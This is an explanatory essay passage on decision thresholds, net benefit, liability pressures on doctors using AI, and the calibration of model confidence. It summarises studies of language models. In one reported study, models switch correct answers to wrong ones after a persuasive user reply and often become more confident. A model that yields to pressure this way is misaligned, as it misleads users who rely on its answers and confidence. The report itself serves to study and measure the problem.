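A clinic that is choosing between tools needs to know how much good each would do at its own threshold. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit. For *n* patients, of whom TP are ill and get treatment (true positives) and FP are healthy and get it needlessly, it is

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × p*/(1 − p*)

The last factor, p*/(1 − p*), equals cFP/cFN and converts needless treatments into an equivalent number of misses. At the 9% threshold it is 0.1, because ten needless treatments are as bad as one miss. The screening tool's net benefit is then 0.045 − 0.095 × 0.1 = 0.0355, which makes it as valuable as a tool that found 35.5 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false flags. Comparing costs gives the same result. Treating nobody costs 500 and following the tool costs 145, so the tool saves 355, which is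 the cost of 35.5 misses.

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against the threshold. Here are some points on the curve for the screening tool, with the net benefit of treating everybody for comparison. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in needless treatments | Follow the tool | Treat everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.0445 | 0.0452 |
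| 5% | 19 | 0.0400 | 0.0000 |
| 9% | 10 | 0.0355 | −0.0450 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0213 | −0.1875 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.0500 | −0.9000 |

At a very low threshold, treating everybody is slightly better than using the tool. Above a threshold of 32%, using the tool does more harm than good, because a flag is never enough reason to treat. Overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

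Net benefit is hard to interpret on its own because it can't exceed the base rate. A net benefit of 0.0355 looks small, but it is 71% of the maximum possible in this clinic. A tool tested in another clinic may have a higher net benefit only because the base rate there is higher. Dividing net benefit by the base rate gives the share of the maximum achieved, which is easier to interpret, but a fair comparison of two tools still requires testing both on the same people.

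The formula also leaves out any harm from using the tool, but this is easy to subtract. If the screening scan does one-twentieth as much harm as a needless treatment, net benefit falls by 0.005 per patient, to 0.0305.

Small samples are a bigger problem. The clinic has only 50 ill patients, so a few more or fewer misses could change which of two similar tools comes out ahead. Defenders of decision curves reply that the clinic has to pick something, so it should pick the tool with the highest expected net benefit and treat the uncertainty as a reason to collect more data. That is reasonable if the clinic can switch tools cheaply, but less convincing if switching means retraining the staff and replacing the scanners.

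People can also misuse the graph by choosing the threshold at which their favourite tool does best, when the choice has to be based on how bad each error is. Patients also differ in how bad they consider each error, but each point on the curve shows what would happen if they all shared one threshold.

### What two costs leave out

The doctor can often decide again later. Suppose the disease grows slowly, the clinic will screen the patient again in a year, and treatment then would still prevent 80% of the harm. If the second screening is sure to find the disease, waiting costs an ill patient 2 instead of 10. The threshold for treating now rises to 1 in 3, or 33%, which is just above the 32% chance that a flagged patient is ill, so the doctor should wait. If the disease would be untreatable by next year, the cost of a miss stays at 10 and the doctor should treat now.

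An irreversible operation differs from a course of tablets because a patient can stop taking tablets when new evidence arrives, which limits the harm from a mistake to what has already happened. The formula can account for this difference, but only if the costs of the two errors include everything that might happen later. People who think of a decision as final tend to leave out those later consequences.

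A second screening helps less if the tool repeats its mistakes. The screening tool misses 5 of the 50 ill patients. If those misses happened by chance, for example because an image was blurred, a repeat scan would miss about one in ten of the 5. But if the tool can't recognise one form of the disease, it will miss the same 5 people every year, and each new all-clear will make their doctors more confident that they are healthy.

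An error can do more harm when many clinics make it at the same time. Different doctors make different mistakes, which tend to come to light at different times, but if a hundred clinics install the same faulty update, they all start making the same mistake on the same day. A health service that could cope with 5 late diagnoses a week might not cope with 500 at once, so the 500th miss could do much more harm than the first. Multiplying the number of errors by a fixed harm per error would underestimate the total.

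The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. An insurer that pays for the treatment might rate a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment, which gives a threshold of 40%. A patient who is terrified of the disease might rate it 20 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 4.8%. The flag's 32% falls between the two, so the insurer would refuse the treatment and the patient would want it, even though they agree on the probability.

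Even a ratio that everyone accepted would not show who is harmed by each error. In the clinic, 95 healthy people undergo a needless treatment so that 45 ill people can get a useful one. Nobody knows before the screening which group they will be in, so most people would probably accept this trade-off. It is harder to defend when one group can see in advance that it will bear most of the harm. In bail decisions, for example, one error harms people who are detained needlessly, and the other harms victims of new crimes.

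### The costs inside a recommended action

Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the flag with a tool that estimates each patient's chance of illness but displays only "treat" or "don't treat". This requires someone to pick a threshold. If the manufacturer picks 9% and the tool estimates that a patient has a 15% chance of being ill, the display reads "treat".

This patient dreads the side effects and considers a miss only 4 times as bad as a needless treatment, so their threshold for treatment is 20%. At 15%, they should decline. But from the recommendation "treat", they can tell only that the chance is at least 9%. If the doctor looked up how often past "treat" recommendations were right and found an average of 32%, the patient would wrongly accept. People who weigh the two errors differently from the manufacturer need to see the probability.

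Even a displayed score may have costs mixed into it. Developers sometimes change the balance of the training data to make a tool more cautious. Elkan shows that to get the effect of a 9% threshold from an algorithm that uses 50%, they should keep all the ill patients and cut the number of healthy ones to a tenth. The algorithm then learns from data in which illness is much more common than it really is. If it learns perfectly, a patient with a true 32% chance of being ill gets a score of 83%. A doctor who took that score for a probability and applied a 9% threshold would count the cost of a miss twice. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, partly because rebalancing has little effect on some common learning methods.

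Even when a user tells a language model the costs, it may recommend an action that doesn't follow from them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. Each case was written out in prose. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed none of their first nine courses. The model has to estimate the chance that the student will drop out, then choose whether to offer academic support. Needless support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is again 9%.

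The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts along with the costs, and asked for a probability and an action. They used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 9% to 91%, and presented the choice in eight ways, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. The presentation did not change the best action. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decisions for each model and style of prompt.

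A model can fail this test in two ways. It can change its probability when it is given the costs, even though the facts about the student are the same, or it can choose an action that contradicts the probability it has just given. The small models did both. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted their stated probabilities. The probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

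Asking the models to reason step by step helped the larger ones. Three of the six then contradicted themselves in 5% to 8% of decisions, while the smaller ones still did so in 15% to 50%.

Yamin and colleagues next fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the action that follows from it under the stated costs. The training didn't try to make the probabilities more accurate. Afterwards, all six models contradicted themselves less often when answering directly, and did nearly as well in fields they hadn't trained on. But when the training had left out a whole way of presenting the costs, 16% to 43% of direct answers to questions presented that way were still inconsistent. Some models that had learned to reason through the costs did worse on such questions than they had before training. The models seem to have learned partly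 a rule for combining costs and probabilities, and partly how particular questions were presented.

In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. For example, the prompt about the student said that support takes about 45 minutes instead of giving the cost of needless support. A model can't determine the right action from that information, so it should give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. Before fine-tuning, models that answered directly correctly identified which costs the prompt gave in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for one of the smallest models and at least 93% for the rest.

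But the models trained to spot missing costs were worse at choosing an action when nothing was missing, getting it wrong 12% to 27% of the time. For five of the six models, splitting the job between two fine-tuned copies worked best. One copy checked whether a problem included both costs and passed complete problems to the other, which had trained only on making the decision. Together, the two copies gave fully correct responses 88% to 99% of the time for those five models.

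These are small models, of the kind an organisation might run on its own computers to save money or keep data private. Based on earlier tests, Yamin and colleagues describe the leading models as fairly coherent but imperfect. The experiment measures only consistency, so a model that gives the student a near-certain chance of graduating, and consistently acts on that, would get a perfect score whether or not the estimate was right. Still, anyone using a small model for such decisions has good reason to ask it for the probability before mentioning any costs, and then to make the decision themselves using the formula for p*.

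### When a mistake costs the decision maker something extra

So far we have assumed that the doctor cares about the same costs as the patient. In practice, a doctor may also worry about being sued and having to explain why they ignored the AI's recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, mathematically model a person for whom a mistake is worse if it went against a recommendation. They suggest two possible reasons. Institutions may investigate bad outcomes more harshly when someone has overruled the software. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains relative to a reference point, and the recommendation may serve as that point. A doctor who overrules a flag and misses the disease then compares the result with what would have happened had they followed the tool.

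Suppose such losses feel twice as bad. If the tool flags a patient, a miss feels like 20 instead of 10, and the doctor's threshold for treating falls from 9% to 1/21, or 4.8%. If the tool gives the all-clear, a needless treatment feels like 2 instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 2/12, or 17%. Both changes make the doctor more inclined to follow the tool's recommendation.

A flag should change the doctor's estimate of how likely the disease is, but not the threshold for treating it. Suppose the doctor talks to a flagged patient, discovers a harmless explanation for the abnormal result, and now puts the chance of disease at 7%. Treating has an expected cost of 0.93 and holding back has an expected cost of 0.70, so the patient should go home. But because of the flag, holding back feels to this doctor like a cost of 1.40, and the doctor orders the treatment despite the harmless explanation.

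McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this effect can make a recommendation worse than none. One remedy is to issue fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to overrule. Another is to let the tool answer "don't know" in borderline cases, which frees the doctor to use their own judgement. The designer could even withhold borderline risk scores. This can help a doctor who is afraid of contradicting the score, although a perfectly rational doctor can only lose from having less information.

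This argument is theoretical and assumes that the doctor and the designer agree about the ordinary costs. A doctor who otherwise gives too little weight to missed diagnoses might make better decisions when afraid to overrule a flag.

Some evidence suggests that the legal risk is real. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient. The share was half when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

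*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the exact figure as 72.9%, and 78.7% for a second case in which the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had found. If lawsuits were a doctor's only worry and the damages were always the same, going from 56% to 73% would make a miss about 1.3 times as costly, which would lower a threshold of 9% to about 7%. This change is smaller than in the example of the doctor who feels losses twice as strongly, but it would still affect many borderline patients.

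Bernstein attributes the result to people's belief that AI "gets everything perfect". That may be part of it, because jurors were easier on the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rates. In the brain case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third. But jurors could also have reasonably blamed the radiologist more because a bleed that software could detect was probably visible, and a careful radiologist should perhaps have seen it too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

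The jurors judged only missed diagnoses. A radiologist who orders a needless scan because of a false flag is much less likely to end up in court, so the legal risk encourages doctors to order scans. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more of them to protect themselves, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws might not remove the incentive to order extra scans if they protected doctors who followed bad advice but not those who overruled good advice.

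Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The averages for 1,202 American adults follow, rearranged by the dose the patient received.

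| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when the AI recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. They were rated 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI recommended it. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose therefore got the lowest rating, having gone against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor could follow only one of the two, and got a similar rating either way.

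These ratings suggest that malpractice law need not stop doctors from following unusual AI advice, though legal scholars had feared it would. Several years earlier, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults.

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians. They were more lenient overall, but they also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). Among 1,358 members of the German public, the AI's support mattered less. All these results come from a single story about one drug dose, in which the patient had already been harmed, so they don't show how often a doctor who overrules an AI system would cause harm or face a lawsuit.

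Other personal consequences push people away from recommendations. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. Workers gave a first answer, saw the recommendation and could then switch. A human resources specialist would rate them, and the best would get an offer of more work at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

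When their use of AI was visible, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at choosing when to switch. Their lower accuracy also reduced their chance of better-paid work. They switched less even though they knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records made no difference.

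The workers may have been right to worry. Almog later invited some of them back to rate one another, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. On average, they marked someone down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. Other results suggest that workers mainly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement.

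A radiologist could feel both pressures. Always following the AI may look weak to colleagues, but overruling it just before a disaster may look negligent to a jury. Looking weak is probably the bigger concern in routine cases, where nobody will investigate a single decision but a supervisor may see the overall pattern. Looking negligent should matter more when a miss could kill someone. This is a guess, because no experiment here tests both pressures on the same people.

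Software can change people's thresholds even if it only checks their decisions afterwards. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied tennis officials before and after 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge a call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. The officials still make the first call on their own. If they wrongly call a ball in, the rally continues, and a successful challenge normally just gives the point to the challenger. If they wrongly call it out, play stops. Even if Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the rally can't be resumed, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, possibly in front of an angry player.

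For the officials, a wrong "out" became the more awkward mistake, and they began to call more close balls in. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, while the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. Overall accuracy near the line didn't clearly change, so there was no sign that officials had become careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and only 109 of the 698 matches came from before its adoption. When the researchers compare only tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift is less precise but still sizeable.

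The shift also changed how much Hawk-Eye was worth to the tournaments. Almog and colleagues compared its value given the calls officials actually made with its value if officials had kept calling as before. If both kinds of uncorrected error are equally bad and corrections have no drawbacks, the shift justified spending about 32% more on the system. If an uncorrected wrong "in" is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected wrong "out", the shift made the system less valuable, even though officials made no more mistakes than before.

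## What a model's stated confidence is worth

A doctor who has worked out an action threshold needs a probability to compare with it, and many models provide one. Suppose the manufacturer releases a version of the screening tool that displays each patient's chance of being ill. The 860 patients who would have been cleared get a score of 0.6%, and the 140 who would have been flagged get either 25% or 95%.

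| Displayed chance of illness | Patients | Ill | Share who are ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6% | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The displayed chance is the tool's stated confidence. It is accurate for the first group and too high for the other two. A doctor who trusted the 95% figure would expect 2 of those 40 patients to be healthy, but 8 are.

### Calibration

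A tool is perfectly calibrated if, among the patients who get any given score, the share who are ill equals the score. Most tools give many different scores, so researchers sort similar ones into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of patients who are ill. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. For the screening tool, it is

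ECE = 0.86 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.018

This result looks excellent even though a fifth of the patients with a score of 95% are healthy, because 86% of all the patients are in a bin with no gap. It also depends on the width of the bins. In a wide bin, scores that are too high and too low cancel out, while a narrow bin may contain too few patients for a reliable count.

A tool that gave every patient a 5% chance of being ill would have an ECE of zero, because 5% of the patients are ill. It would also be useless, since the doctor already knew the base rate. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum standard that real forecasts should do better than a forecaster who always states the base rate.

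The Brier score distinguishes these two tools better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The screening tool scores 0.025, and the tool that always gives 5% scores 0.0475.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a patient's true chance of illness is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

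(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same whatever the forecaster states, so the forecaster does best by stating *q*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Without the square, the rule would not be proper. If a patient has a 30% chance of illness, a forecaster who states 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one who states 0% has an expected absolute error of only 0.30.

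Brier scores are hard to compare between clinics with different rates of illness, though. Among the general public, where 1% are ill, a useless tool that gives everyone a 1% chance of illness scores 0.0099, which beats the good tool's 0.025 in the original clinic.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well scores separate one kind of case from another. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The screening tool has an AUC of 0.93. The tool that always gives 5% has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

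For a model that answers questions, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures an ability that Li and Steyvers call metacognitive sensitivity. In their experiment with coloured dots, they randomly assigned each of 110 people to one of five AI assistants. Each person judged 100 animations, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. People's first answers were right 55% of the time.

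| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The last AI was right less often than the other four, but people did better with it than with three of them. For example, suppose an AI is right 55% of the time and its confidence is high exactly when it is right. A person can follow it when its confidence is high and use their own judgement otherwise. If their own judgement is right in 55% of the remaining cases, they will be right in 55% + 0.45 × 55%, or about 80%, of all cases. Suppose a second AI is right 66% of the time but its confidence is uninformative. If the person is equally unsure about every question, the best they can do is always follow this AI and be right 66% of the time.

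This works only if the person can fall back on their own judgment when the AI's confidence is low. Someone who is almost never right alone is always better off with the more accurate AI. The participants also saw the correct answer after each of the 100 animations, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Chatbot users rarely get that feedback.

### When miscalibration does harm

In the earlier example, 40 patients have a score of 95%, and 80% of them are ill. If the treatment is an operation so dangerous that a needless one is 9 times as bad as a miss, the doctor should operate only when the chance of illness is above 90%. A doctor who trusts the 95% operates on all 40, and the 8 needless operations do as much harm as 72 misses. Operating on nobody would have led to 32 misses. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and operating on all 40 is the right decision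 because both 95% and 80% are above it.

A wrong score leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold lies between the score and the true frequency. The patients with a score of 25% have a true frequency of 13%, so the score leads to a wrong decision if the doctor's threshold is 20%, but not if it is 9%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't take decision thresholds into account, so it can greatly overstate the harm from miscalibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days with the lower forecast and 80% of the days with the higher one. The ECE is 0.2, which is large, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing from the miscalibration.

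Other measures of calibration can understate the harm. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. Some calibration measures change only slightly when forecasts change slightly. By those measures, the error is about 0.0001, because a forecast of 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one.

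Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the late 1990s that predictions are calibrated exactly when no user, however serious each kind of error is for them, could do better by reinterpreting the predictions, for example by treating every 95% as 80%. If the predictions are calibrated, 80% of the patients with a score of 80% are ill, so the best action for an 80% chance of illness is also the best one for that group. If they aren't calibrated, some score differs from the true frequency of illness among the patients who receive it, and a user whose threshold for acting lies between the two would gain by reinterpreting that score.

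Real predictions are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much users can lose by trusting them. A forecaster usually doesn't know who the users are or how much harm an error does them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compare what each possible user gets by trusting the forecasts with what that user would get by relying on the base rate every time. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall for any user, with payoffs limited to a fixed range. If it is zero, no user would have done better with the base rate alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a good Brier score doesn't guarantee this for every user.

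U-calibration is a fairly weak requirement. Hu and Wu point out that a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day has no U-calibration error, because no user would prefer to hear "50%" every day. But a user who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 20% carries it every day, and would gain a lot by learning that 25% means no rain.

Hu and Wu's own measure, the calibration decision loss, includes this loss. It is the most any user could gain per decision from replacing every score with the actual frequency of the outcome among cases given that score, on a scale where the worst result is 0 and the best is 1. Hu and Wu show that it is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. The screening tool's ECE is 0.018, so miscalibration lowers any user's average result by at most 0.036 per patient.

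This loss is very hard to measure from real records. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives every patient a slightly different score, such as 41.3% or 41.7%. Each score appears in the records only once, for a patient who was either ill or healthy. The reinterpretation that best fits those records turns each score into 0% or 100%, so the measured loss stays large however many records the clinic collects.

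*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking users to round the scores before acting on them. Its measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds every score to a grid and compares the rounded scores with what happened. The grid is coarser when the miscalibration is worse. If the measure is 0.02, for example, users should round to multiples of 1/64, and none will then lose more than 0.08 per decision on average.

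The new measure also needs less data than earlier ones that protect every user. Cutting the estimation error to a tenth took about 1,000 times as many cases with the best earlier measure, but takes somewhat more than 100 times as many with the new one. The researchers prove that no measure of this kind could do much better. An alternative called cutoff calibration needs just as little data, but it considers only reinterpretations that keep the scores in the same order. In the researchers' experiments, it stopped tracking users' losses when the best reinterpretation would have changed the order.

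### Recalibration and subgroups

The simplest way to fix a miscalibrated tool is to replace each score with the frequency observed in past cases, so that 25% becomes 13% and 95% becomes 80%. The past cases should be ones the developers didn't use for training (held-out data), because a tool's scores usually look better on the cases it learned from.

With many different scores, developers fit a curve instead. Platt scaling uses two numbers, *a* and *b*, to adjust the log odds of each score, where the log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

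new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds

For the screening tool, *a* = −1.0 and *b* = 0.81 turn the three scores into 0.6%, 13% and 80%, which are all correct. Temperature scaling is simpler because it fixes *a* at zero and adjusts only *b*. To turn 95% into 80% it needs *b* = 0.47, but this turns 25% into 37%, moving it further from the true 13%. Temperature scaling only makes scores more or less extreme, so it can't correct a tool that overestimates the risk for everyone.

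Neither method improves discrimination, because both leave the scores in the same order. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) report a real example in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, Platt scaling cut the ECE on trivia questions from 0.046 to 0.013. The AUC was still about 0.5, so the model's confidence was calibrated but gave almost no indication of which answers were right.

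Recalibration also goes out of date when the base rate changes. Suppose the clinic recalibrates the tool and then starts screening the general public, of whom 1% are ill instead of 5%. If the tool responds to ill and healthy people as before, Bayes' rule implies that only about 43% of people with a recalibrated score of 80% will be ill.

Even in the original clinic, a score that is right on average can be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose the 40 patients with a recalibrated score of 80% are 20 men, 19 of whom are ill, and 20 women, 13 of whom are ill. The score is right for the 40 as a group, but it is 15 points too low for the men and 15 points too high for the women. A doctor with a threshold of 70% would treat the women when it would be better not to.

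Multicalibration, introduced in 2018 by computer scientists studying fairness between groups, requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, so the list might include women, people under 60, and women under 60. This is a much stronger guarantee than calibration on average, but a tool's scores can still be miscalibrated for people who share a feature that isn't on the list.

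It also takes a lot of data, because small groups give uncertain rates. With records of only 20 women, the clinic can't tell whether the score is too high for women in general or whether fewer of these 20 happened to be ill.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

There are three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model. The first uses token probabilities. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives a score, but this score measures how predictable the wording was, so an answer can score low because there were several good ways to phrase it.

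Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Differences in wording matter less here, as long as someone can tell which answers mean the same thing. Repeated queries cost more, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. This is the only method that works in an ordinary chat window without extra effort.

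None of these is consistently best. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, compared them on three small models from 2024. They asked each model a question, recorded its confidence, and then sent a reply that tried to persuade it to change its answer. The table gives the ECE on trivia questions, in percentage points, before and after this reply.

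| Model | Token probabilities | Repeated answers | Asking the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6 → 26 | 20 → 28 | 22 → 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 → 33 | 15 → 26 | 44 → 58 |
| Gemma2-9B | 10 → 15 | 31 → 36 | 26 → 31 |

Before the reply, token probabilities were the best method for two of the models, and repeated answers were best for the third. After the reply, the error was higher in every case. Llama changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and it was often more confident in the new answer. In about 24% of the conversations where its token probabilities rose, the answer had gone from right to wrong. Someone who argues with a chatbot until it agrees, and then asks how sure it is, may therefore get a worse answer with a higher confidence score.

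Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state at each turn. For Llama, this cut the error after the persuasive reply from 26 points to about 2. The method requires access to that internal state, so developers can use it but users can't.

### Overconfidence

The numbers language models give for their confidence are usually high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at the same few high values even when the answers were wrong.

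Rewarding a model for good calibration during training can make it less confident overall without making its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One existing method gives the model a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its confidence, as in the Brier score. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way, its ECE fell but its AUC didn't improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

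The researchers argue that the model couldn't learn from confidence levels it never tried. In this kind of training, the model produces responses and learns from the rewards they get. If it almost never gives a confidence of 30%, it has little chance to learn that 30% would have received a higher reward.

They therefore added a stage of training on examples that covered the whole range of confidence. The target for each example was the average of two numbers, the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and whether this attempt was right (1 or 0). For a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. Over all attempts, these targets average 40%, so they stay calibrated while also teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. Across 16 sets of questions, the extra stage improved both calibration and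 discrimination for all five training methods they tried.

Models also convey confidence through their wording, with phrases such as "clearly" or "it might be". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate the wording of each step of a model's reasoning from 0 (very tentative) to 1 (completely decisive). On problems from a mathematics olympiad, DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 63% of the time and its wording scored 0.83. On a very hard set of expert questions, it was right 6% of the time, but its wording scored 0.68.

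That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because many individual steps can be correct even when the final answer is wrong. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which was hard to measure. On the expert questions, three ways of estimating the internal confidence of another model, QwQ-32B, gave 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82. All three showed a mismatch with the wording, but its size varied. Training a model to reason at length didn't reliably fix the mismatch, nor did prompts that had helped models without such training.

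### Single claims and changing knowledge

One confidence score for a long answer doesn't help the reader find the wrong claim in it. Abbasli and colleagues used a model to split answers into short claims, gave each claim its own score, and recalibrated the scores on held-out data. For GPT-4o (2024), the expected calibration error on trivia questions, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.006.

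The same approach failed on questions built around common misconceptions. Asking why Einstein failed mathematics at school, for example, assumes that he did. On such questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412, because it confidently made claims that followed from the false assumption. Having a second model cross-examine the answer worked much better, with an ECE of 0.112.

The gap between 0.006 and 0.412 is due to the scoring methods as well as the questions. On the trivia, a claim's score depended on how many repeated answers contained it, and on the misconceptions it depended on the model's own check of the claim. The method with the ECE of 0.006 had an AUC of only 0.62, compared with 0.77 for ordinary token probabilities. Token probabilities would therefore be better for deciding which claims to check first, even though they were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.090.

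Confidence scores can also become outdated when a model's knowledge changes. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the same models saved at different points in their initial training. A confidence method can do well by learning which questions are hard, without detecting whether a particular version of the model can answer them correctly. To distinguish these abilities, the researchers picked out questions that one version got right and another got wrong. A question's difficulty is the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

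The researchers compared two methods on Marin 8B, an open model, using questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One method measured agreement between alternative answers. The other was a confidence estimator trained on the same model versions it was tested on, which would be impossible for future versions. Agreement did almost as well over all the questions, with an AUC of 0.886 against 0.890. It fell further behind on questions where the model's knowledge had changed, with 0.760 against 0.825.

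Training an estimator on several versions of a model at once helped it work on later ones. But a company that tests a confidence score on one version and then updates the model can't assume the score is still reliable on the questions the update affected. An average over all questions could easily hide a drop in reliability on those questions.

### How often leading models guess

Most of these experiments used small or old models. For the leading ones, there are good data on a simpler form of confidence, which is whether a model answers at all when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. A model can answer each question or decline. The firm reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

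hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

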